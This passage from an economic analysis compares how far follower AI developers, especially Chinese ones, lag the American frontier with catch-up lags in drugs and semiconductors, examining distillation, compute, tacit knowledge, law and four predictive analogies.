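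A worked solution gives the student model the steps to the right answer, which it would otherwise have to find by trial and error. The teacher model also has to solve each problem only once. A former Alibaba engineer describes this advantage in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne.

When DeepSeek released R1, it tested how much a student model can learn. It trained smaller models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 family on about 800,000 examples. The table gives their scores on AIME and the easier MATH, which are competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. Model size is the number of parameters used for each word, and R1 has many more in total.

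| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME. On GPQA it scored less than nine points above the 25% expected from guessing. Distillation therefore gave even a tiny model a good method for ordinary mathematics problems, but not the ability to solve the hardest ones or a broad knowledge of science. Alibaba had also pretrained all the students, and distillation did not replace that pretraining.

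Estimates of how much computing power distillation saves vary just as widely. Epoch AI found that Qwen models distilled from R1 needed several times less pretraining to reach a given GPQA score, and orders of magnitude less to reach a given MATH score. The evidence on broader ability is indirect. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one part of its training. Human raters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, although OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge. Epoch AI's Anson Ho concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

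Followers also need to do their own reinforcement learning. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Ho cites, argues that reasoning well across many kinds of task typically requires a model to learn from its own attempts on a large scale. A follower must therefore build or buy training environments, which are collections of tasks with an automatic way to check whether the model succeeded. The claim that distillation cannot replace this stage rests on an expert's judgement rather than a controlled experiment.

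### Accusations of distillation on an industrial scale

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. American officials had warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July that some of the companies' conduct could amount to intellectual-property theft. According to AsiaOne, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

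Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, and that the government encourages it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba's researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from the food-delivery company Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide programming work.

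These papers are good evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, but weak evidence about why the best Chinese models are so close to the frontier. GPT-4o was almost two years old by the time of the Meituan paper, and the student models were mostly small. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation would leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

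Anthropic has published more specific allegations, which the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, collected in October 2026. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* describes the counts as unverified lower bounds that cover different periods. The last column assumes that each exchange with Claude contained about 10,000 tokens (pieces of words), a figure Lambert suggested for MiniMax.

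| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Approximate text |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion tokens |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion tokens |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion tokens |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion tokens |

For comparison, DeepSeek's 800,000 examples from R1 came to about 4 billion tokens. Lambert thinks 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model late in training. On these figures, Alibaba and MiniMax had enough material for distillation to matter a great deal.

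But the companies with more exchanges didn't always get better results. Alibaba allegedly had almost 200 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, yet its best model of summer 2026 scored only about one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Moonshot, with about an eighth of Alibaba's exchanges, scored higher than both. This comparison is crude because the companies may have used other teachers, a few well-chosen examples can help more than many poor ones, and some of the counts stop months before the models came out.

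### Main cause or one of several

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. The essay *America First* argues that Moonshot's Kimi K3 definitely borrowed something from American models, but that the borrowing does not explain all of its abilities.

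American officials and Anthropic want stricter controls, and people close to Chinese developers would prefer to credit their engineers, so everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Benchmark scores can't settle it either, because a model that learned a skill from Claude may score the same as one that learned it independently. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without answers from American models and compare the results, but only the developers could do this at full scale.

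It is more likely that followers keep up for several reasons than through distillation alone. If distillation typically cuts the computing power needed by a factor of a few, it cannot by itself make up for a tenfold shortage, and the student models still need pretraining and probably reinforcement learning. Chinese developers have also published methods that American developers use. Distillation could still be the largest single cause, and it may matter much more in fields such as mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check.

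### What the law protects

Distillation is not illegal, so developers rely mainly on their contracts with customers to prevent it. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. A developer can close the account of a customer who breaks the terms, or sue. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and suing a company abroad is slow and uncertain.

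Other laws protect parts of a model. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers secret training methods and unreleased parameters, but it expressly allows reverse engineering and independent discovery. It is unclear whether collecting millions of a model's answers in breach of a contract counts as lawful reverse engineering. Copyright is a poor fit because a US appeals court ruled in 2025 that a copyrighted work needs a human author, and a model's answer may not have one. A patent can cover a particular method, but not the ability to solve a mathematics problem.

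The legal argument is therefore mostly about how a follower obtained the answers. SCSP also treats distillation as a standard technique and objects to companies using deception to do it without authorisation. A rival that reaches the leader's level with its own methods and data generally needs no permission, and no law gives the first developer years of exclusive rights to a capability.

### Computing power for training and for research

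Leading developers have far more computing power than most followers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

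Larger Chinese companies are less short of money, but they still invest much less than their American counterparts. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. Export controls also limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and Washington announced further restrictions in November 2026.

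Yet the final training run of a leading model can be small. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He adds that outsiders have typically overestimated these figures, and that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains in capability. Anthropic had earlier disclosed that Claude Sonnet 3.7 took fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025).

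A run of this size, 10^26 operations, would cost a follower roughly $140 million. This assumes renting Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, with each performing 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, a realistic rate, so that the run takes about 70 million chip-hours. Alibaba could pay for more than a hundred such runs a year from its planned investment. If the cost of the final run were the main obstacle, the largest Chinese companies should already have overcome it.

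Kaplan nevertheless calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers must train many smaller models to learn which ideas work, and a follower that knows the leader's general approach still has to work out the details. MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Because computing power helps produce better algorithms, the two are not really rival explanations of progress.

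A simple model in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, expresses this relationship:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

With as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of the computing power, a follower would progress at about 35% (10^−0.45) of the leader's speed. It would need more than six times as many researchers as the leader to keep up. The exponents are assumptions, and the formula leaves out anything the follower learns from the leader.

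Followers probably stay as close to leaders as they do largely because they learn from them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a follower with the leader's methods but a tenth of its training compute would need about 15 months to reach the leader's present level. The measured lags of four to eight months correspond to a training compute disadvantage of only about two to three times. Distillation and good engineering could account for the difference. Followers may also devote a larger share of their compute to their best model, which would make the gap in training compute smaller than the gap in spending.

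Ho thinks the overall gap in computing power has not changed much so far, which would explain why the lag has not either. The computing gap could soon widen as American companies build much larger data centres. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be growing. Leaders can also use their best models to speed up their research before anyone else can use those models.

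### Secret methods and tacit knowledge

Leaders think their unpublished methods are worth protecting. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found most informative, saying its aim was to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This shows that Anthropic believes the information could help rivals, but not how many months it would save them.

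Much of that information may be secret without being tacit. A leader could write down a better setting for a training run in one line, and a rival that obtained it could use it the same day. Tacit knowledge would be the skill of noticing that a run is going wrong and knowing what to try next. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, gives the best description of something similar in AI. It reports an impression that engineers must work hard just to keep thousands of chips busy as the chips get faster and the systems larger. Outsiders see only that the company trained a bigger model.

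Past breakthroughs suggest that secrecy delays followers by months rather than years. Once a company knows something is possible, it can concentrate its research on finding out how. After OpenAI presented o1, several developers released their own reasoning models within months. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the idea in about two weeks, though this is hearsay. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

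A copy made from limited information may be worse than the original. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins. Knowing only AlphaFold 2's general design, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. In a standard competition, AlphaFold 2 scored about 90% and RoseTTAFold about 80%. The missing details could explain the difference, but the academics also had perhaps half the computing power.

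If know-how were mostly tacit, hiring would be the best way to acquire it. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, roughly a twofold difference after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Some researchers move from leaders to followers, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but others move the other way.

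DeepSeek seems to have managed without many researchers returning from abroad. CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly deliberately hired researchers trained in China. Samsung, by contrast, relied on engineers from American chip companies. This suggests that a follower in AI can learn more from papers, open models and its own experiments than a follower in semiconductors could. However, the evidence from AI is limited to one company and a second-hand account of its hiring.

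The evidence that tacit knowledge delays AI followers is thin. It consists of a leader's decisions about secrecy, a few cases of imitation, salaries and engineers' impressions. Economists studying chip factories could count defects and compare plants, but AI developers publish no comparable records of failed training runs. The half-year lags of Google, xAI and Meta suggest that money and chips are not enough to prevent a delay, but tacit knowledge is only one possible reason.

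### The lag if American developers slowed down

Several American AI leaders have discussed slowing development to leave more time for safety work. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that if American companies did so without an agreement with China, the present lag would matter less than the gap that remained after the slowdown.

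The effect of an American slowdown on Chinese AI depends on where Chinese capabilities come from. Some come from China's own chips, talent and data. Others depend on the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models for research. If American progress slowed, some of this help would slow too. Distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a great deal and is comparatively easy to reduce.

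Suppose a follower is eight points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index and gains 14 points a year, and the leader stops improving. If the follower's progress is all its own, it catches up in about seven months. If half its progress depends on the leader and that half ends at once, it needs about 14 months. Both cases start from the same eight-point lag, so measuring today's lag does not distinguish them.

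But the help would probably not end at once. A leader that stops improving its models may still sell access to them, and a follower can keep learning from a better model until it has nearly caught up. The slower rate would then apply mainly to progress beyond the leader's level. To gain the extra seven months in the example, American companies would have to restrict distillation as well as slow down. Even then, they would gain little time if most Chinese progress is homegrown, so the dispute over distillation affects estimates of how much time these measures would gain.

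## Comparing drugs, chips and frontier AI cause by cause

Chinese AI models have matched American records after about half a year on average. In recent drug classes, the second drug has arrived more than two years after the first. SMIC's newest chips came five years after TSMC's equivalents, and generics follow the original drug after about 13 years. A lag of a few months can be long in a fast-moving field, so the comparison also needs to adjust for each sector's pace.

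### The lags in years and in generations

The table divides each lag by the usual time between product generations. DRAM makers introduced a new chip about every three years. TSMC went from 7nm in 2018 through 5nm and 3nm to 2nm in late 2025, averaging about two and a half years per step.

The drug figure comes from the approval dates that DiMasi and Paquette list. Three generations of cephalosporin antibiotics began in 1971, 1979 and 1989, and three generations of quinolone antibiotics began in 1964, 1986 and 1996. Prilosec, the first of a newer class of drugs for stomach acid, came 12 years after Tagamet. These five intervals range from eight to 23 years, and their median is ten.

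| Events compared | Lag | Time between generations | Lag in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to second drug in a class, 1970s | 10.2 years | 10 years | 1.0 |
| First to second drug in a class, 2005–2011 | 2.3 years | 10 years | 0.2 |
| Launch of a small-molecule drug to its first generic | about 13 years | 10 years | 1.3 |
| Leader's first 64K DRAM sample to Samsung's | 4 years | 3 years | 1.3 |
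| Leader's first 4M DRAM sample to Samsung's | 0.5 to 1 year | 3 years | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| TSMC's volume production of N6 to SMIC's first N+3 chips | 5 years | 2.5 years | 2.0 |
| American record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to first Chinese match | 6.5 months | 8.5 months | 0.8 |

Samsung was four years behind at the 64K chip, or about 1.3 generations at three years per generation. At the 4M chip it was six months behind, or about 0.2 generations. Generics have the longest lag in years, and AI has one of the shortest. SMIC has the longest lag in generations, and AI followers are more generations behind than the makers of recent follow-on drugs.

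That ranking depends on what counts as a generation of AI. The table counts the 8.5 months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as one generation, but two other definitions give very different results.

| One generation of AI | Length | A 6.5-month lag in generations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | 0.2 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 8.5 months | 0.8 |
| One ECI record to the next, September 2024 to June 2026 | about 1.75 months | 3.7 |

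AI followers are as close behind as the makers of recent follow-on drugs under the longest definition of a generation, but further behind than SMIC under the shortest. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 held the top score for about a year and that the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. If a generation were defined as the length of GPT-4's lead, the lag would be about 0.5 generations; using o1's lead, it would be about 2.

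The middle definition seems the most comparable with the other sectors. A new record can be less than one point above the last, which is a much smaller step than a fourfold increase in memory. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is too large, because OpenAI released o1 and o3 in between, and both were large advances.

The choice of generation length matters less for drugs. Whether a generation is eight or 12 years, recent follow-on drugs are 0.2 to 0.3 generations behind, and generics are 1.1 to 1.6 behind. But Novo Nordisk's two obesity drugs, Saxenda and Wegovy, came only 6.5 years apart. At that pace, generics would be two generations behind, the same as SMIC.

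Followers also face different tasks in different rows. A Chinese AI model has to match the leader's score, while a second drug only needs approval and may be worse than the first. Ranking the sectors by lag therefore provides little evidence of which one AI resembles, and the causes of the lags are more informative.

### Approval rules and exclusivity

Legal changes have clearly altered imitation lags in drugs. Gupta estimated that each additional secondary patent delays the first generic by 10.6 months, and China's reform cut the wait for permission to begin trials by about 400 days. The legal scholar Syed argues in the *Yale Law Journal* that the costly knowledge in this industry is the clinical test data, not the compound. On that view, lawmakers largely determine a generic's lag by choosing how long to protect the data.

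Long lags can also arise with little protection from regulation or patents. Samsung and SMIC needed no regulator's approval for their chips, and Qimonda's patents cost a tiny fraction of what CXMT later lost while learning to make DRAM.

AI has no approval requirement or period of exclusivity like those for drugs. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, is the most detailed published comparison of AI with older industries, and it finds that patents do little to protect AI models. Much AI research may be too abstract to patent, and patent offices move more slowly than the field. Google's researchers published the Transformer openly.

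American restrictions on distillation would come closest to exclusivity. The Center for Data Innovation reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed H.R. 8283, a bill to use export controls and sanctions against foreign companies that systematically copy from American models. A White House memorandum, NSTM-4, describes foreign distillation campaigns as a threat to national security. Unlike a drug patent, which blocks even a rival that invents the same molecule independently, these measures would still let a developer reach the same capability by its own methods.

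In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) asks policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they restrict it. Strict enforcement would itself provide some evidence, much as China's insurance reform did for drug trials. If Chinese models then fell further behind on private tests while American followers did not, and nothing else had changed for Chinese developers, the loss of distillation would be a likely reason.

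*Position* (2025) proposes requiring leading developers to release small "analog" models, 0.5% to 5% of the size of their best ones, and cites the Hatch-Waxman Act as a precedent for disclosure that respects a company's lead. The comparison is incomplete, because drug originators got longer patents and data exclusivity in return, and AI developers would receive nothing similar.

Compulsory safety testing would not necessarily lengthen the lag either. If a leader and a follower are developing models at the same time and both must test for two more months, both release two months later and the lag stays the same. If only American developers must test, an average lag of 6.5 months falls to 4.5. The lag grows only if the follower waits for the leader's release before starting, or if it faces a slower regulator, as Chinese drug companies did before 2015.

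### Capital and equipment

Capital affects the lag most clearly in chips. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2025) describes Rock's law, by which the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. It also reports that TSMC's capital spending is typically 30% to 50% of its revenue. Samsung averaged 40% while it was catching up, which is within the range that TSMC now needs to stay ahead. According to a white paper from ICLE, a law and economics think tank, a chip maker that misses one process generation can lose customers for years.

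More money did not reliably shorten the lag. Samsung caught up after investing through a slump, but Hitachi and NEC also had wealthy parent groups and eventually left the business. In Chinese drugs, the prospect of insurance payments seems to have increased the number of followers more than it sped up the first one.

The capital needed for frontier AI has risen faster than the cost of a chip factory. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an Epoch AI estimate in *Three theses on AI value capture* that the cost of training a leading model has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate the cost rises 33-fold in four years, while the cost of a chip factory doubles under Rock's law. Anthropic's fairly small training runs of 2026 suggest that final runs have since become a smaller part of the cost of staying at the frontier.

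An AI follower without a data centre can also rent enough chips for a large training run, whereas a company without a chip factory cannot rent an EUV production line for three months. Export controls make renting chips harder for Chinese developers, but not impossible.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) calls lack of computing power a main obstacle to joining the frontier, and predicts that many more companies would reach it if gains from larger training runs slowed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest American cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release. Yet the average lag of open-weight models only widened from three months in October 2025 to four in early 2026, far less than would be expected if the absolute amount of capital determined the lag.

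Followers' computing power relative to leaders' probably matters more than the absolute amount, and Ho thinks this ratio has changed little. But a follower with a favorable ratio can still lag. Azoulay and colleagues mention Meta's plan to have 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $10 billion, by the end of 2024, and in August 2026 Meta's best model was still six months behind.

Computing power also sets a minimum delay for a follower that waits. Epoch AI points out that a developer that learned all of a leader's methods on release day would still have to train a model, which might take three months. Training alone would then account for three eighths to three quarters of the measured lags, which range from four to eight months.

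### Tacit knowledge and learning from use

In chips, know-how moved with people, which often shortened the lag. Samsung hired engineers from American companies, and Hynix recovered after hiring an engineer from Samsung. Intel's staff had to spend a year in Oregon before they could reproduce the company's own process elsewhere. Biosimilar makers likewise have to work out a manufacturing process that the original drug's label does not describe.

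Azoulay and colleagues expected the same of AI. They compared training a model to a craft, in which experienced researchers develop an intuition for designs, data and settings that textbooks seldom cover. As a precedent they cited recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. The science behind it was public, but for years the technique spread only as fast as pioneers could train others in their laboratories. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that secrecy and tacit knowledge protect AI leaders well, but expected that protection to weaken as engineers changed jobs.

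The record since then fits a weaker version of that claim. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of 4.3 months between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 on one benchmark. DeepSeek reportedly had few researchers trained abroad, so training in a leader's laboratory was evidently not necessary to get that close. It may still help a company close the remaining gap. After a hiring spree, Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 with a score that GPT-5.2 Pro had first reached four months earlier, but Meta's next model, in August, was no closer to the frontier.

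Chip makers also learned from their own production, and AI developers may similarly learn from their customers. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that serving a model generates data that a rival cannot buy or easily reproduce. If this data mattered a great deal, the companies with the most users would pull steadily ahead of their rivals.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo doubt that it works this way for business customers, whose contracts usually forbid developers from training on their data, though they think coding may be an exception. The ECI has shown no steady divergence so far, which is consistent with their view. But its tests might miss improvements that matter mainly to a model's regular users.

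### What the product reveals

A copier can learn nearly everything needed to make a pill by analyzing it. With an electron microscope, they can measure a chip's dimensions but learn very little about the hundreds of steps used to produce it. AI models fall somewhere between the two, because a customer can collect millions of answers that are useful as training material but can't see the parameters or the training method.

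Changes in what imitators could use have mattered most in drugs, where copying became cheap once generic makers could rely on the originator's trial results. In chips, Samsung shortened its first project by buying Micron's design, but Hyundai also bought designs and still had poor yields.

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) offers more general evidence from competitions. When participants keep their solutions secret, only the current record holder can build directly on the best solution, and everyone else has to beat it without seeing it. The paper extends this argument to AI, drug discovery and advanced chipmaking. If this is right, AI followers should do best where developers publish their work, and leaders should keep breaking their own records where work is kept secret.

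Distillation may also transfer some abilities better than others. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* argues that a student model learns its teacher's answers but not how the teacher recovers from mistakes, which matters in long tasks. A follower could therefore come close to the leader on short benchmark questions but remain well behind on work that takes many steps.

The evidence on long tasks is mixed. In the simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got much less far than the best American models. But *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth, whereas nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1. Followers seem to have improved greatly at long tasks since early 2025. If the argument about recovery is right, distillation alone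 should not have allowed this.

### Four predictions for AI followers

Economists, investors and an AI executive have compared AI with drugs or chips, mostly to predict profits or the number of companies. Their publications do not compare the lags on a common scale or test them in the way described below, so the generation table, predictions and tests are original to this comparison.

| If frontier AI resembles | its followers should |
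|---|---|
| follow-on drugs | work in parallel with the leader, arrive in groups and trail by a short time |
| generics without exclusivity | copy cheaply, push prices down and take most of the sales |
| DRAM | trail by less each generation, until a well-funded one takes the lead |
| leading-edge logic chips | become fewer, and stay behind as long as others deny them tools |

#### Follow-on drugs

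In an August 2025 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed AI models as separate businesses, each with its own profits and losses. Foundamental's *Are AI Companies Airlines In Disguise?* reports that Amodei compared them with drugs. A company pays to develop each model, then sells it until it becomes obsolete. Foundamental, an investor, objects that AI has neither patents nor switching costs to protect the income. This objection matters less for comparing lags than for comparing profits because, as Azoulay and colleagues point out, drug patents seldom stop a rival from developing a different molecule in the same class.

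AI followers arrive in groups. In four weeks of July and August 2026, six American and Chinese companies released models that scored within about two ECI points of one another. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) describes a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers competing with three leading American ones. Six companies in two countries would be very unlikely to reach the same level within a month if each depended on rare know-how.

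A short gap between leader and follower proves racing in drugs but not in AI. Drug trials take so long that a close follower must have started before the leader's approval. An AI developer with a three-month training run could start after the leader's release and still match it within half a year. The close arrivals in AI could therefore come from six companies racing independently or studying the same American models.

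The order of arrival also looks less random in frontier AI than in drugs. Nearly one in three follow-on drugs had entered human trials before the drug that won approval first, whereas American companies set all 13 ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026. The drug analogy fits the many followers in AI well, but it fits the leaders less well.

#### Generics without exclusivity

In March 2026 the investor Tunguz compared Chinese AI models to a supermarket's own-brand ibuprofen, which contains the same molecule as Advil and costs 80% less. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million output tokens for V3, while OpenAI charged $14 for GPT-5.2. Tunguz also reports that Chinese prices fell by 90% in 2024, as we would expect if the analogy holds.

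However, the products were not equivalent. Even the improved DeepSeek V3.2 scored seven points lower than GPT-5.2 on the ECI, a gap of about six months of progress, although Tunguz says that V3 matched GPT-5.2 on most benchmarks. The FDA would not approve a generic that differed this much from the original. Prices per token can also be misleading, since one model may use many more tokens than another to finish the same task.

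A year after a drug loses protection, generics have about three quarters of the market. AI sales have not shifted in this way. According to Tunguz, OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $22 billion in 2025, while Chinese AI companies earned $1.8 billion. Tunguz attributes the difference to price. American models cost about seven times as much per input token on average, so a twelvefold difference in revenue would mean that the two American companies sold less than twice as many tokens. This rough estimate suggests that Chinese companies had a substantial share of use despite their small share of revenue.

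Garicano and Saa-Requejo defend a version of the analogy that does not depend on the products being equivalent. They argue that customers can change AI provider by altering a setting, so cheap open-weight models limit what a leader can charge. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* similarly describes models as largely undifferentiated and selling access to them as a difficult business to sustain. Yet Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that Anthropic expected revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $4.8 billion in the first. Many customers were evidently still willing to pay for a lead of a few months.

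The comparison with generic drugs works best for older AI capabilities. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. A leader's model therefore loses its price advantage quickly, but by then the leader is usually selling a better one. A drug company whose patent expires seldom brings out replacements every few months.

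#### DRAM

Samsung closed a four-year lag over five generations and then took the lead. Anthropic's recent progress looks similar, since it narrowed OpenAI's lead before setting the ECI record in June 2026. But Anthropic was already among the leaders, and it set the record by less than the margin of error.

Chinese developers fit the pattern less well. They had a chance to catch up in late 2024, when reasoning models began something like a new generation and nobody had much experience with them. DeepSeek-R1 came within five weeks to four months of the leaders. The gap on the ECI has since stayed roughly between three and seven months, according to the AI newsletter Interconnects, whereas Samsung's gap kept shrinking at the equivalent stage.

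Samsung also needed seven years, though, and Chinese developers have been following GPT-4 for less than four. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* gives some support to the view that they will catch up, since the 6% performance gap is down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months.

The main weakness of this analogy is that Samsung invested about twice as much of its revenue as the industry average, while Chinese AI companies spend less than their rivals. Garicano and Saa-Requejo put private AI investment in 2025 at $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures must omit much of what companies spend from their own income, because Alibaba alone plans to invest more each year than the Chinese total. Investment is still clearly higher in the United States, and a follower in Samsung's position is more likely to be a company like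 Google or Meta than Moonshot or DeepSeek.

#### Leading-edge logic chips

Several authors expect AI to become as concentrated as chipmaking. Azoulay and colleagues predicted in 2024 that a few companies would control the best models because they controlled the computing power, data and other assets that entrants need. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) suggests that only a few developers may survive as the Intel and AMD of AI. It also says the comparison is flawed because anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them at almost no cost, which nobody can do with a chip factory.

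The prediction holds at the top of the field, where OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies close together in mid-2026. It fails just behind them, where at least six AI developers were within about half a year of the leaders in August 2026. In chips, by contrast, companies such as GlobalFoundries and UMC gave up on the newest processes. Three of the six AI developers, Google, Meta and xAI, could buy the best chips, so lack of access to tools cannot be the general explanation for why developers trail the leaders.

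Ahmed, who warns of a lag of up to nine months, expects export controls and a crackdown on distillation to have more effect in future. That is worth taking seriously because the AI industry not only resembles the logic-chip industry but also buys its products. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a SemiAnalysis projection that AI processors will take 60% of the output of TSMC's 3nm process in 2026 and 90% in 2027, up from 9% in 2025. Chinese developers who cannot buy those processors must smuggle them, rent them abroad or use chips from SMIC.

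Part of SMIC's five-year lag in chips could carry over to Chinese AI models, though so far these have been only about half a year behind. Better algorithms, distillation and rented computing power can make up for a lot of missing hardware. The most important open question for this analogy is whether they still can once the leaders' new data centres are running.

### Two ways in which AI differs from drugs and chips

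An AI model can help its developer write code, choose experiments and train a successor, whereas a statin does not help its maker discover the next statin. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that the gains from using AI this way were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. The leaders could then extend their lead even if the ratio of their computing power to their followers' stayed the same.

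Suppose the leader and the follower both gain 14 ECI points a year and the follower is eight points behind, a lag of just under seven months. If the leader's own models then raise its rate of progress by a quarter, to 17.5 points a year, the gap grows to 11.5 points after one year. The leader passed the follower's current level about eight months earlier, but the follower needs almost ten months to reach the leader's current level. Benchmarks measure the backward-looking lag, so they would understate the change.

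In frontier AI, a follower can also use the leader's product to help build its own. Moonshot's engineers could in principle write training code with a new version of Claude the day Anthropic releases it, although Anthropic's terms forbid using its models to develop competing ones. A generic drug maker gets no comparable help from using the original drug. Chip makers do design new chips on computers that use their rivals' chips, but those computers don't supply the knowledge needed to raise a factory's yield.

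Selling access to a model therefore ends, or at least weakens, the leader's exclusive use of it. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for three and a half months before customers in general could use a similar model. During that time, the company could do its own research with a tool that most followers lacked. After that, its remaining advantage was that it could run more copies.

Epoch AI notes that leaders may also keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. They would lose sales, but they would preserve their research advantage and make distillation harder. Drug companies and chip makers have rarely faced this choice, because a drug or memory chip earns nothing until somebody buys it. Their past lags therefore cannot show how far behind AI followers would fall if a leader kept its best model for its own research.
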